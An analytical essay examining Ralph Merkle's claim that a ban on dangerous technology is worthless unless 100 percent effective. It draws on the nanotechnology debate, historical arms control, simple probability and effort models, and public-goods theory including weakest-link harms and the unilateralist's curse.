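# The "99.99% effective ban" argument: does an unregulated remainder make arms control pointless?

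## What did Ralph Merkle claim, and what was he answering?

The "99.99 percent" argument is an objection to bans on dangerous technologies. It holds that some people or governments will ignore any ban and develop the technology anyway. On this view, a ban that binds almost everybody prevents nothing and only lets the people least inclined to be careful get there first. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who had helped invent public-key cryptography in the 1970s, put the argument in this form in June 2000, during a dispute about nanotechnology. Others have used the same reasoning against treaties on many kinds of weapons and against limits on artificial intelligence.

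Merkle was arguing against *relinquishment*, which means choosing not to develop a technology, or the knowledge behind it, because it is too dangerous. Relinquishment can be a private choice, but on a large scale it needs a *prohibition regime*, meaning a treaty or law that forbids something, together with its inspections, penalties and norms. *The remainder* is the states, groups or capacity that the regime fails to bind because they never joined, cheat or escape notice. Merkle's argument is about what the remainder can do once everyone else has stopped.

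### Assemblers and gray goo

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build things one atom or molecule at a time. The physicist Richard Feynman raised the possibility in a 1959 talk, and the engineer Eric Drexler developed it in detail in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The proposed technology's central device is the assembler. In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), the law professor Glenn Reynolds describes it as a bacterium-sized machine that would follow a program, seizing individual atoms with sticky manipulator arms and pressing them together until they bonded. Reynolds likens genetic engineering to making clothes by training spiders and silkworms, which limits you to what the animals can spin. An assembler would be more like a computer-driven loom, and it could work in diamond or heavy metals, which living cells handle badly or not at all.

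A single machine that small would take far too long to make anything big enough to hold. In early designs, assemblers therefore built more assemblers first. Thirty rounds of copying would turn one machine into about a billion.

The copying also frightened people. A replicator that could live outdoors and feed on plants and soil would keep copying itself, and Drexler himself warned that such machines could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days." Nanotechnologists called this the gray goo problem. Robert Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, called it "ecophagy" and worked out physical limits on how fast it could happen, such as the energy the replicators would need and the heat they would give off. Gray goo is one of the purest imagined cases of *weakest-link harm*, which occurs in full if a single actor anywhere succeeds.

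### Joy's case for giving the technology up

Bill Joy, the cofounder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, brought this worry to a wide audience in April 2000 with *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay in *Wired* magazine. Joy had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and was no opponent of technology. The essay covers genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together because products of all three might copy themselves.

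Joy contrasted the new technologies with the weapons of the twentieth century. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programs tended to need large-scale activity. The new technologies would require only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials, so individuals and small groups could do what only states had done before. Companies were also developing these technologies for profit, which made military-style secrecy hard to imagine.

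Joy reached relinquishment largely by ruling out the alternatives. Leaving Earth would abandon most of humanity, and the danger might follow the emigrants. Drexler had proposed an active shield of defensive nanomachines, a sort of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy thought it could develop autoimmune problems and attack the biosphere itself. He was left with limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

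Joy cited biological and chemical weapons as proof that this was possible. The United States had given up biological weapons unilaterally, and the world had followed with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. (The Soviet Union signed the first and violated it on a huge scale.) Joy admitted that verification would be hard. Inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work across whole commercial industries, companies would have to give up some secrecy, and scientists would have to be willing to report colleagues who broke the rules.

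Joy wrote in the essay that cutting the world's nuclear arsenals to 100 weapons would eliminate the threat of extinction from them, so he was content with a nuclear relinquishment that left some weapons in place. He could not say the same about replicators, since by his own account one laboratory accident might cause extinction. He was asking for a ban on exactly the kind of technology where a leak would do the most harm and, because knowledge alone is enough to make it, would be hardest to find.

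### Merkle's reply

Merkle first answered Joy in person on April 1, 2000, when both men spoke at a Stanford symposium hosted by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. According to *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, which an attendee, csy, wrote for the technology site Slashdot, Merkle said that people first needed to find out whether nanotechnology would favor attackers or defenders, which called for more research rather than relinquishment. Joy asked him which side biological weapons favored, and Merkle said he wasn't sure.

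The better-known reply came that summer in an interview in *Ubiquity*, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Merkle then worked at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, and Zyvex Labs' notice *Ubiquity Magazine (June 27, 2000)* lists the interview as "Nanotechnology: Designs for the Future." The key passage appears in *Merkle to ACM*, a post from the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology organization that Drexler founded and Merkle advised. Merkle said that backing away from these technologies would not block them but would ensure that "the most responsible parties will not develop them." He argued that a relinquishment, "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all." If it is 99.99 percent effective, he said, then the .01 percent who ignore it is "the group that will develop it."

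Merkle makes two claims here, and one could be true without the other. The first is that an incomplete ban has no effect. The second is that it has a bad effect, because it changes who develops the technology. Neither accounts for the possibility that a ban could delay the technology. A ban that held it off for thirty years and then failed would count, on Merkle's wording, as "not effective at all."

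The percentage is also vaguer than it looks. Merkle's .01 percent seems to be a share of people, or about 600,000 worldwide in 2000. That would be more than enough if any one of them could build an assembler in a garage, but they might all fail if building one required an entire industry.

Joy had already offered a partial answer in his account of why the United States gave up biological weapons. He wrote that such weapons would take an enormous effort to create, but that once they existed, others could easily duplicate them, and they could fall into the hands of rogue states or terrorists. If a technology spreads this way, the remainder gets it mainly from the responsible parties, so their stopping does some good even if nobody follows. Merkle's argument assumes that the remainder can invent the technology by itself, while Joy's assumes that it mostly copies. Neither man gave much evidence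 for his assumption in 2000, and the answer surely varies from one technology to another.

### The two premises

Merkle set out the argument more fully four years later in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). Freitas and Merkle argue that attempts to block research on molecular nanotechnology would make the world more dangerous because they will fail and "will preferentially block or slow the development of defensive measures by responsible groups." They grant that a fully effective ban might work in theory, but doubt that stopping all groups for all time is feasible.

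They mostly treat the first premise as obvious, defending it only with Reynolds's prediction that bans would drive research underground, often with secret government backing. This attitude was common in the field. The historian of science Cyrus Mody (2004), in *Small, but Determined*, traced it to nanotechnology's roots in futurism, which gave the field its own unusual versions of technological determinism, the idea that technology follows a course people cannot much alter. "Blocking all groups for all time" is also a very strict standard, and a ban that fails to meet it can still delay development by decades.

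The second premise has more support. Freitas had concluded in 2000 that countermeasures against rogue replicators should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. If he was right, and the careful laboratories stopped while a careless one carried on, its replicators would meet no defense. Joy replied later that year that any such shield looked "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone deploying it.

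The second premise depends on the question raised at Stanford, whether defense can work. Early research is worth a lot if a shield can work, but if attackers win whatever the defenders do, a ban gives up no protection and the case for letting responsible groups press ahead loses most of its force. By January 2001 Merkle had concluded that defense could work. In an opinion piece excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Merkle in Spectrum*, he described distributed surveillance that would spot arms buildups and replicating factories that would turn out defensive equipment in huge quantities. Both his account and Joy's picture of a shield attacking the biosphere were projections about machines that nobody had built.

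Freitas and Merkle also recommend that responsible groups move fast while governments slow or hinder development by "nations of concern." This is in tension with their first premise, because it would be an imperfect restriction on the people a ban supposedly cannot stop. Slowing development is different from blocking it, so the advice can make sense, but only if delay is worth having. The *Ubiquity* formula gives delay no value.

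### The ban that Merkle accepted

A few paragraphs later, Freitas and Merkle recommend starting with a "carefully targeted moratorium or outright legal ban" on the most dangerous designs, with lighter regulation for the rest. They credit the idea to Freitas, who in 2000 called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with autonomous foraging replicators built as nonbiological hardware. That moratorium would have exempted software simulations and biological work that other guidelines already covered. They also cite Drexler and Chris Phoenix, who wrote in 2004 that governments could and should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine.

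The proposal relies on a conclusion that Drexler and others had reached by 2004, that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators. A nanofactory could be a fixed machine full of tiny fabricators that would be useless once removed from it. Gray goo, by contrast, would need replicators that could move about, protect themselves, carry their own blueprints, digest raw materials and build copies. Nobody would have to combine all these abilities to get the economic benefits of molecular manufacturing, so banning the combination would do little economic harm.

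A moratorium on foraging replicators conflicts with Merkle's "100 percent" statement of 2000 if the statement is taken literally. Some people would ignore the moratorium, as with any other, and by Merkle's rule it would only guarantee that one of them built the first replicator. Freitas and Merkle acknowledge that legal bans do not stop a small criminal fraction, and they mention drug users, regimes that use poison gas and states that try to build atomic bombs in secret. Their remedy is better monitoring, with defenses in place beforehand. They do not suggest dropping the bans, and they list the treaties against chemical weapons and the limits on nuclear weapons among society's rational responses to dangerous technology.

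The two positions can still be reconciled if Merkle's claim is narrowed. The second premise applies to a ban on the whole field, but not to a ban on foraging replicators, which leaves careful laboratories free to study nanofactories and build defenses. Merkle can therefore consistently hold that a ban some people evade is worse than no ban when it also stops others from developing defenses against what the evaders build. This is a serious objection to Joy's proposal, but it is much narrower than the slogan and gives little reason to reject a treaty that forbids a weapon and allows research on protection.

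### Kurzweil's middle position

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, reached much the same conclusion by October 2000. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy that the dangers were real but rejected his remedy as too broad. He argued that nanotechnology was the result of a trend toward miniaturization across all of technology, with many separate groups pursuing many separate goals, so no one could shut it down like a single project. Abandoning the field would push it underground and give "less stable, less responsible practitioners" a monopoly. In a later article, excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Fine-grained relinquishment of nanotechnology*, Kurzweil added that a campaign for broad relinquishment would distract people from building defenses.

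But Kurzweil did want relinquishment "at the right level," which he called fine-grained. His main example was a proposed Foresight Institute guideline under which nanotechnologists would agree not to develop physical entities that can replicate in a natural environment. Another example was a ban on replicators that carry their own copying instructions. Merkle had designed an alternative, the broadcast architecture, in which a replicator must receive its instructions from a secure central server, so copying stops if the signal is cut. Kurzweil and Joy had discussed relinquishment, and Kurzweil thought their only real disagreement was about how fine-grained it should be.

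Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses. People keep releasing them, but defenses keep improving, and he estimated the damage at less than 0.1 percent of the benefit from computers and networks. The comparison is weaker than he thought, because damage from computer viruses is mostly *cumulative harm*, which grows with the amount released, so stopping most of them is nearly as good as stopping all. Kurzweil conceded that viruses are not usually lethal, and answered that people would respond far more intensely to something that was. Perhaps they would, but a faster response doesn't help if the first release has already done unacceptable harm.

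### Reynolds's four problems

In 2003, Reynolds made the most lawyerly version of the argument and added a decimal place to the percentage. He argued that a ban on nanotechnology research would face at least four problems that could not be overcome.

The first problem Reynolds raises is definition. A ban on assemblers alone would permit a great deal of research that someone could readily turn into an assembler, so it would only drive the last stage of the work underground. A ban broad enough to catch that research would also catch precision chipmaking and much of biotechnology. The second problem is concealment. Nanotechnologists worked with computers and with scanning microscopes that were inexpensive and often homemade, so inspectors would have no enrichment plants or unusual chemicals to look for. The third is bureaucracy. Officials would have to approve every project close to the banned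 research, which would slow honest researchers and do little to catch dishonest ones.

The fourth problem, and for Reynolds the biggest, is that a ban must be "both universal and perfect to be any good." A ban that stopped 99.999 percent of research but missed a few secret projects in rogue states would probably do as much harm as no ban, with none of the benefits. It would even make things worse, because the rogue states would have a monopoly and everyone else would lack countermeasures.

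The first three difficulties are real, but they apply to nanotechnology as it stood in 2003. Reynolds himself noted that nuclear and chemical weapons programs, by contrast, do leave things for inspectors to find. He also expected telltale equipment to appear once nanotechnology matured, but dismissed this because he thought a ban would have lost its credibility by then. That dismissal seems too quick, because inspectors who can detect only the final stages of development may still detect them in time to act.

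Taken literally, a ban that was 99.999 percent effective would leave very little research. Congress had just passed a bill authorizing nearly $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research, and 0.001 percent of that is $37,000, which would not buy anyone a monopoly on a world-changing technology. Reynolds obviously means a few well-equipped state programs, but a ban that missed those would have stopped far less than 99.999 percent of the work that matters. He also remarks in a footnote that gray goo had turned out to be virtually impossible to cause by accident and quite difficult to create on purpose. That weakens his argument, because the harder the technology is to build, the less likely a small unregulated remainder is to build it.

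### The British explosives law of 1875

Freitas and Merkle also quote with approval a historical example from Reynolds. He wrote that fear of high explosives led Britain in 1875 to outlaw "all private experimentation in explosives and rocketry," and that as a result German missiles fell on London instead of British missiles on Germany.

The *Explosives Act 1875* in fact set up a licensing system, which covered rockets as well as gunpowder, dynamite and fireworks. Gunpowder could be made only in lawfully existing or licensed factories, and making it elsewhere carried a penalty of up to £100 a day. But the same section exempted anyone making a small quantity "for the purpose of chemical experiment." Section 45 (*Explosives Act, 1875*, Irish Statute Book) also let licensed manufacturers make new explosives on a small scale for trial if they notified the government.

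The Act did get in the way of amateurs. On Easter Saturday 1937, a Manchester rocket club fired its models before a crowd of hundreds. One of them burst, and flying metal caused minor injuries. The police summoned four members. Eric Burgess, who led the club, described these events in a bulletin of the British Interplanetary Society (1938). The defense argued that the Act did not cover small experimental quantities, but the magistrate disagreed. He did not rule on whether a space rocket was a firework, and he suggested that the prosecution drop the case if the club's president promised to stop mixing potassium chlorate with sulfur. He said the law was meant to protect the public and the experimenters, not to prevent experiments.

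Smithsonian magazine's *H.M.S. Moon Rocket* gives Reynolds more support. It reports that the Act kept members of the British Interplanetary Society from launching real rockets, so they designed a moonship on paper while Wernher von Braun's team in Germany was close to working out how to pump liquid fuel. Von Braun had come up through an amateur rocket society, so the loss of British amateurs may have mattered. But the British group was also broke, while the German team had ample funds, and most of the British members were teenagers and young men. Becklake and Perera (2018), in *The Rocket in Britain 1900-1939*, agree that Britain's contribution was minor beside those of Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union, though they find a surprising amount of rocket work in certain fields.

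The Act hindered British hobbyists, but it was a safety law for private makers and did not stop the British government from funding its own rockets. Germany built the V-2 because its army paid for it. One country's domestic law is also weak evidence about how a nearly universal ban would work.

### What became of the dispute

No government or treaty banned molecular nanotechnology. President Bush signed the $3.7 billion research bill in December 2003. The nearest thing to a restriction was a voluntary code, the Foresight Guidelines, which Freitas and Merkle date to 1999–2000 and trace to discussions and workshops in the 1990s.

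No one is known to have built an assembler. In an undated essay, *Why you should care about molecular nanotechnology*, Merkle noted that people had come to apply the word "nanotechnology" to stain-resistant pants and sun tan lotion. The charity evaluator GiveWell reviewed the original idea under its newer name in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015). It found that academics paid the idea little explicit attention, although related fields such as DNA nanotechnology were active.

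Joy thought the enabling breakthrough quite likely within twenty years. Kurzweil put self-replicating machines at least one decade away and probably more than two. The responsible 99.99 percent have now been free to work on assemblers for more than 25 years and have not built one. This does not refute Merkle, who was talking about what happens once a technology comes within reach, but it makes it hard to believe that the other .01 percent would have built one in those years under a ban.

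## When is an almost complete ban worth nothing?

Merkle's 99.99 percent could measure several things, such as the share of actors that a ban binds. The United Nations has 193 member states, so a treaty that all but one of them obeyed would bind about 99.5 percent of states, and no treaty with even one holdout could reach 99.99. This measure also ignores size, counting Nauru and China equally. A share of research effort, which is what Reynolds counted, accounts for size, but a dollar spent copying a finished design achieves more than a dollar spent inventing one. A share of capacity would count what the work requires, such as enrichment plants or trained engineers. Capacity tends to be useful only above some minimum, so a group with one percent of what a reactor needs can't build one.

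The percentage could also measure the chance of success. A ban that cut the chance of anyone building the weapon by 99.99 percent would turn a certainty into a risk of one in 10,000, and nobody would call that ineffective. So Merkle must be counting actors, effort or capacity, and inferring that the chance of success hardly falls. For that inference to work, and for the ban to do harm as well as no good, four things have to be true:

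1. The remainder can build the technology alone, without help from the people who have stopped.
2. It can do so soon, before the delay has done anyone much good.
3. One success is enough to cause the full harm.
4. The ban costs everyone else a defense that would otherwise have worked.

An almost complete ban achieves nothing if the unregulated remainder can succeed alone and soon, and one success is enough to cause the harm the ban was meant to prevent. The ban would be worse than nothing if it also removed the defense against that harm.

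### Many small attempts

If n laboratories work independently on the same problem, and each has a chance p of solving it in a given year, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 10,000 laboratories, a 1 percent chance each and no ban, at least one will almost certainly succeed in the first year. The table shows how the chance of success changes as a ban removes laboratories.

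| Laboratories left | Share bound by the ban | Chance of a success within 1 year | Chance within 20 years | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none | almost 100% | almost 100% | 2.5 days |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | almost 100% | 8 months |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% | 87% | 7 years |
| 1 | 99.99% | 1% | 18% | 69 years |

Merkle is right that a small unregulated remainder can defeat a ban. A ban that covers 99 percent of these laboratories achieves almost nothing over twenty years, because the remaining hundred are more than enough to succeed in that time. But a 99.99 percent ban leaves only one laboratory, which probably won't succeed within twenty years.

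The remaining risk depends on the expected number of successes, which is roughly the number of attempts left, times the chance that each succeeds in a year, times the number of years. For the lone laboratory over twenty years, it is 0.2. A ban that is also 99.99 percent effective could instead leave the 600,000 people of Merkle's .01 percent. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year, the expected number would be 0.6 a year, and the odds of at least one success would be even after about 14 months.

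Merkle also complained that a ban puts the technology in the wrong hands. Over twenty years, the ban in the table replaces the near certainty that many will possess the technology with an 18 percent chance that one laboratory will. This reduces the expected harm unless sole possession is more than about 5.5 times as harmful as general possession (1 divided by 0.18). Over a century, the laboratory's chance rises to 63 percent, and the ban no longer reduces the expected harm if sole possession is more than about 1.6 times as harmful.

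A ratio of 5.5 is conceivable for an ordinary weapon, since a sole possessor need not fear retaliation. The only wartime use of nuclear weapons came when only one country had them. It is harder to see how gray goo could produce such a ratio, because a replicator that destroys the biosphere does the same harm however many other people own one. The gap would have to come entirely from defenses the others would have built, which would have to avert more than 82 percent of the harm.

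The formula holds only if the laboratories succeed or fail independently, an assumption that makes the ban look more effective than it is. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that any competent laboratory could solve the problem within a year, and a 50 percent chance that none could ever solve it. Then one laboratory is as likely to succeed as 10,000, so closing 9,999 of them does not reduce the chance of a solution. Real technologies fall somewhere between this example and full independence, because rival teams share many of the same obstacles.

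### One large project

Other technologies depend more on sustained work than on luck. Suppose a task needs 10,000 units of effort and the world supplies 1,000 a year, so the task takes ten years. If a ban leaves only 0.01 percent of that effort unregulated, the remainder supplies 0.1 units a year and would need 100,000 years to finish.

That result depends on the task staying the same size, which it rarely does, because tools improve and components get cheaper. Suppose the effort required halves every year. After t years the task needs 10,000 ÷ 2ᵗ units of work, and a group finishes when its accumulated work reaches that total. The whole world would finish after about 2.2 years, and the 0.01 percent remainder after about 12.9 years.

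| Share of effort left | Years needed if the task stays the same size | Years needed if the task halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 100 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 7.1 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10.0 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 12.9 |

Cutting the remainder to a tenth multiplies the wait by ten if the task stays the same size, but adds only two or three years if the task halves every year. With yearly halving, an almost complete ban delays completion by about eleven years, which might be valuable but is not prevention. If the task halved every five years instead, the world would need 5 years to finish it and the remainder about 54. How fast the task shrinks therefore matters more than another decimal place in the ban's effectiveness.

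### Who makes the work easier?

A ban can slow that process if the research it stops is what makes the work easier. Sean Howard made roughly this point against the nanotechnologists in *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction* (2002), which called for an "Inner Space Treaty" modeled on the 1967 treaty that bars weapons of mass destruction from outer space. Physicists in the 1930s had pressed on partly for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first, and Howard thought terrorism was the comparable fear in 2002. But he argued that terrorists can hope to acquire new means of mass destruction only by "pilfering and diverting from a highly-developed knowledge-base and infrastructure." If the remainder mostly copies, as Joy also assumed, a ban could stop the halving in the effort model, and the remainder would again need 100,000 years.

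Howard offered little support for this claim, but Freitas and Merkle's book reproduces a good example from the journalist Clive Thompson's 2004 reporting on computer viruses. The most skilled virus writers published their code but did not release the viruses. The people who did release them were often "script kiddies," who could not have written the code themselves. One Austrian programmer had put a free program online that generated a malicious virus after a few clicks. In this case, the people willing to do the damage depended on skilled programmers who were unwilling to do it themselves.

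Some evidence also suggests that outsiders can develop a technology without help. Reynolds reports that Drexler at first kept quiet about nanotechnology because he feared its dangers, then decided that if he could think of it, others could too. He later found that Feynman already had. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat also told nobody at first when he realized in 1939 that uranium fission might produce a chain reaction, but others were doing similar experiments. Spies in the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union build its bomb, but historical work cited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that the Soviets would have succeeded without them within another year or two.

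These cases are less contradictory than they look. Drexler and Rotblat had ideas, which are easy to rediscover. The Soviet Union had a superpower's industry and could do the remaining work itself. Howard's claim is most plausible for the terrorists he was writing about, because they have neither a research base nor an industry.

Even a small group may benefit from progress that a ban does not cover. A ban on assemblers alone would not have stopped computers and microscopes from improving, and a ban wide enough to do so would have faced Reynolds's problem of definition. The task may therefore shrink almost as fast under a narrow ban as it did before. A broad ban could slow it, but few governments would accept the consequences. In the effort model, this is a more serious difficulty for relinquishment than the odd rogue laboratory.

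### Weakest links

Both models measure the time until the first success, but whether the first success is the one that matters depends on the kind of harm. Economists address this question in the theory of public goods, which everyone shares whether or not they paid. The standard theory adds up what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules are possible. Under a "weakest-link" rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides, while under a "best-shot" rule, only the largest contribution counts.

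Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link is Anarchia, a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a stretch of dyke along his own shore. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everyone, so building another stretch higher doesn't help. A ban on gray goo would work the same way, because if one laboratory in 10,000 released a replicator, the restraint of the other 9,999 would protect nobody.

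A review of the economist Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* notes that the world can mitigate climate change without Monaco and Montenegro, because they emit too little to matter. The harm from emissions is cumulative, so a 99.99 percent cut would be a major success. By contrast, the review treats polio eradication as a weakest-link good, because the disease survives if any country fails to eliminate it.

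Hirshleifer's theory supports Merkle on what a leak does, but supports him less on whether there will be one. Hirshleifer found that people undersupply weakest-link goods less badly than ordinary public goods. On Anarchia, it is pointless to rely on your neighbor's dyke while neglecting your own, since you would drown too. In a simple two-player version, each player gives up 1 to contribute, and each gains 2 only if both contribute. If each expects the other to contribute, both do better by contributing.

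If each country expects the other to stay out, both do better by staying out, and the problem gets worse with more countries. In a game with 193 countries and the same payoffs, contributing is worthwhile only if there is at least an even chance that all 192 others will contribute. If they decide independently, each must be about 99.6 percent likely to contribute. A government that shares Merkle's pessimism about the others has good reason not to join, and staying out would help make that pessimism come true.

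The world has nonetheless reached 100 percent at least once, when it eradicated smallpox. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, concluded that this success was not inevitable. Some countries could not eliminate the disease without help from others, and the money was hard to raise even though the global benefits were more than 400 times the costs. The case is encouraging, but eradication was easier than a weapons ban in one important respect, because countries had little to gain from letting smallpox spread among their own people.

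A country can gain a great deal from a weapon. For this reason, AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, classes nuclear non-proliferation as a "mutual restraint" good, separate from weakest-link goods. Countries supply it by not doing something that many of them have strong reasons to do. This makes a holdout more likely than on Anarchia, but one holdout doesn't necessarily cancel everyone else's restraint.

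In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, the economist Michael Brooks identified a more basic flaw in the dyke story, which is that an islander can build a dyke all the way round his own land. If two people split a square island down the middle, each has two sides' worth of shore to protect, and a wall along the boundary makes it three. The cautious owner pays half as much again and stays dry whatever his neighbor does. If the neighbor then dykes his own shore too, they have built five sides where cooperation would have needed four.

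Many harms look like weakest-link harms only because nobody has built a defense against them. A vaccine or an air defense system can protect a country even after another has broken the rules, though at a higher price than if everybody had obeyed. Where such defenses exist, a violation does less harm than Merkle supposed. But his worry about losing defenses also becomes more serious, because a broad enough ban might forbid them.

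### The unilateralist's curse

Merkle assumed that the people who ignored a ban would be the least responsible, but a model with much kinder assumptions also supports him. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take some drastic step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery or spraying sulfates into the air to cool the planet. Each estimates the value of the step, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive.

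Suppose the true value of the step is −1, so it is a bad idea, and people's errors in estimating that value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone mistakes it for a good idea about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about one half with four people and 97 percent with twenty. The formula is still 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, but p is now the chance that one person misjudges the step. The outcome depends on the most optimistic judgment, even if the average one is sound. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

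One of their examples is a clear case of weakest-link harm. In the mid-nineteenth century Australia had virtually no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm." Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, and everyone else's restraint did nothing to prevent it.

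The curse therefore gives Merkle a reason to expect the remainder to be worse than average even if nobody in it means harm, because the people who carry on will include those who most underestimate the danger. National laws may only shift the problem to the level of countries, since the country with the most optimistic view is the most likely to allow the work.

But on the same numbers, cutting the group from twenty to two lowers the chance of a mistake from 97 percent to 29 percent, so an incomplete ban can help a great deal. Bostrom and colleagues see laws and agreements as ways to lift the unilateralist's curse. They cite the American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA. The pause held until a conference settled on guidelines the following February.

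They also describe the reverse problem, in which any one member can spoil a good plan. In Norse mythology the god Baldr could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused. Treaties that need every signatory's ratification have the same weakness. Requiring Merkle's 100 percent before a ban can start gives the most reluctant government a veto over it.

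Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the mathematics but doubted that the curse applies very often. He found it hard to believe that a single city would start cooling the planet over the objections of the rest of the world. International institutions already exist for such disputes, and negotiations continue until the powerful states at least grudgingly agree and the weaker objectors are few enough to overrule. Many projects also involve several groups working in sequence. A researcher who is too hopeful about a new drug molecule does little damage, because later trials exist to catch the side effects.

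Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, where society has not yet built such protections. The technologies Joy worried about fit that description rather well, but a weapon that takes years to test, manufacture and deploy does not, since other governments have time to notice and object.

The curse concerns people who are mistaken about the common good, but selfish actors who fully understand the danger may also go ahead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race, with advanced AI as its main case, in which the winner takes most of the prize but everyone suffers if the technology causes a catastrophe. A catastrophe would harm the first and second mover equally, so it cancels out when each compares winning with losing. The racers therefore deploy even when the expected value is negative. The paper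 calls this range of conditions the "suicide region" and finds that it grows as the risk of catastrophe rises.

This is good support for the idea that danger alone will not stop the remainder, but it applies less well to a single holdout, which has no rival to beat. The risk of ruin should then affect its decision again. An almost complete ban might therefore remove the main motive for rushing, provided the holdout believes that the others have stopped.

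### The vulnerable world

Bostrom gave the most extreme case for Merkle's arithmetic in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagined that physicists in the 1930s had discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could close physics departments and confiscate glass, but somebody would work out the secret or keep some glass, and many cities would be destroyed even if nearly everyone obeyed.

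Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition." He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a halving of world output that lasts more than a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from doing something that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. The condition also includes a wide range of human motives, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual," would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

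Two of Bostrom's cases show how much depends on the harm done by each successful attempt. In both, the unregulated remainder is the same size, and five semi-skilled people need a year to make the weapon. If the weapon is one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, the great majority of cities would probably survive. If it is a germ that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years. In another case, a much worse version of global warming, many people each do slight damage, and Bostrom writes that it is tolerable if a few polluters "slip through the cracks."

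Bostrom also considers how much it would help to reduce the number of people who want to destroy the world. If one such person is enough to cause devastation, the number would have to fall to zero. More generally, he estimates that halving the number would cut the risk from this type of technology by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows in advance whether causing devastation with a new weapon would take one such person or thousands, so he spreads his uncertainty evenly over several powers of ten. Halving the number covers about three tenths of one power of ten, which is 5 to 10 percent of a range of three to six powers of ten.

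A 99.99 percent reduction is much bigger than a halving, because it covers four powers of ten. On the same assumption, it would remove two thirds of the risk if the range were six powers of ten, and nearly all of it if the range were four or less. Bostrom doubts that anyone could change human motives so thoroughly, so a ban would instead have to keep materials and skills away from the people who would misuse them. That is feasible only for technologies that need something scarcer than glass.

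Bostrom agrees with Merkle that relinquishing technology in general is hopeless, but he asks what it would take to get from 99.99 percent to 100 rather than concluding that the responsible should race ahead. His answer for the worst cases is near-total enforcement, through constant surveillance within countries and a world authority that can overrule them. In one sketch, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software monitors the feed. Bostrom estimates that this might cost less than 1 percent of world output, and he concedes that it could help a tyrant stay in power. If the hypothesis is true, an ordinary ban might fail as Merkle said, but ordinary defenses might fail too, leaving only grim choices.

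### What a delay is worth

Even a ban that is bound to fail changes when the technology arrives. Bostrom points out in a note that people who say "if I don't develop it, somebody else will" tend to forget this. If a scientist's work made no difference to when a discovery arrived, it would be a waste of effort.

Bostrom argues that delaying a dangerous technology by even one month could matter if it brings a significant risk every month until defenses are ready. He favors slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he says makes sense even if every possible technology will eventually be invented. His example is a method of enriching uranium with lasers. It might make nuclear energy slightly cheaper, but it would also make bomb material easier to produce, so he thinks scientists should not work on it.

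In the effort model, the value of a delay can depend on whether defensive research continues during it. Suppose again that the work needed to build the weapon halves every year, so the weapon arrives after 2.2 years without a ban and after 12.9 with one. If a defense takes five years to develop, the world is exposed for 2.8 years without a ban. Now compare two bans with the same size of leak. If the ban stops work on the weapon but allows defensive research, the defense is ready almost eight years before the weapon. If the ban stops both, and defensive work begins only when the weapon appears, the world is exposed for five years, nearly twice as long as without a ban.

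The better kind of ban is not always possible to draft. In 2002 the US Army was paying the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 50 million dollars to develop nanotechnology for soldiers, including uniforms that could block biological weapons. The institute's director also looked forward to the psychological effect that troops who could leap 20-foot walls would have on an enemy. Howard took this as a sign that the defensive and offensive uses of nanotechnology are hard to tell apart, and that an adversary might think it dangerous to try to distinguish them. When defensive research requires the forbidden work, a ban has to either give up some defense or leave a loophole.

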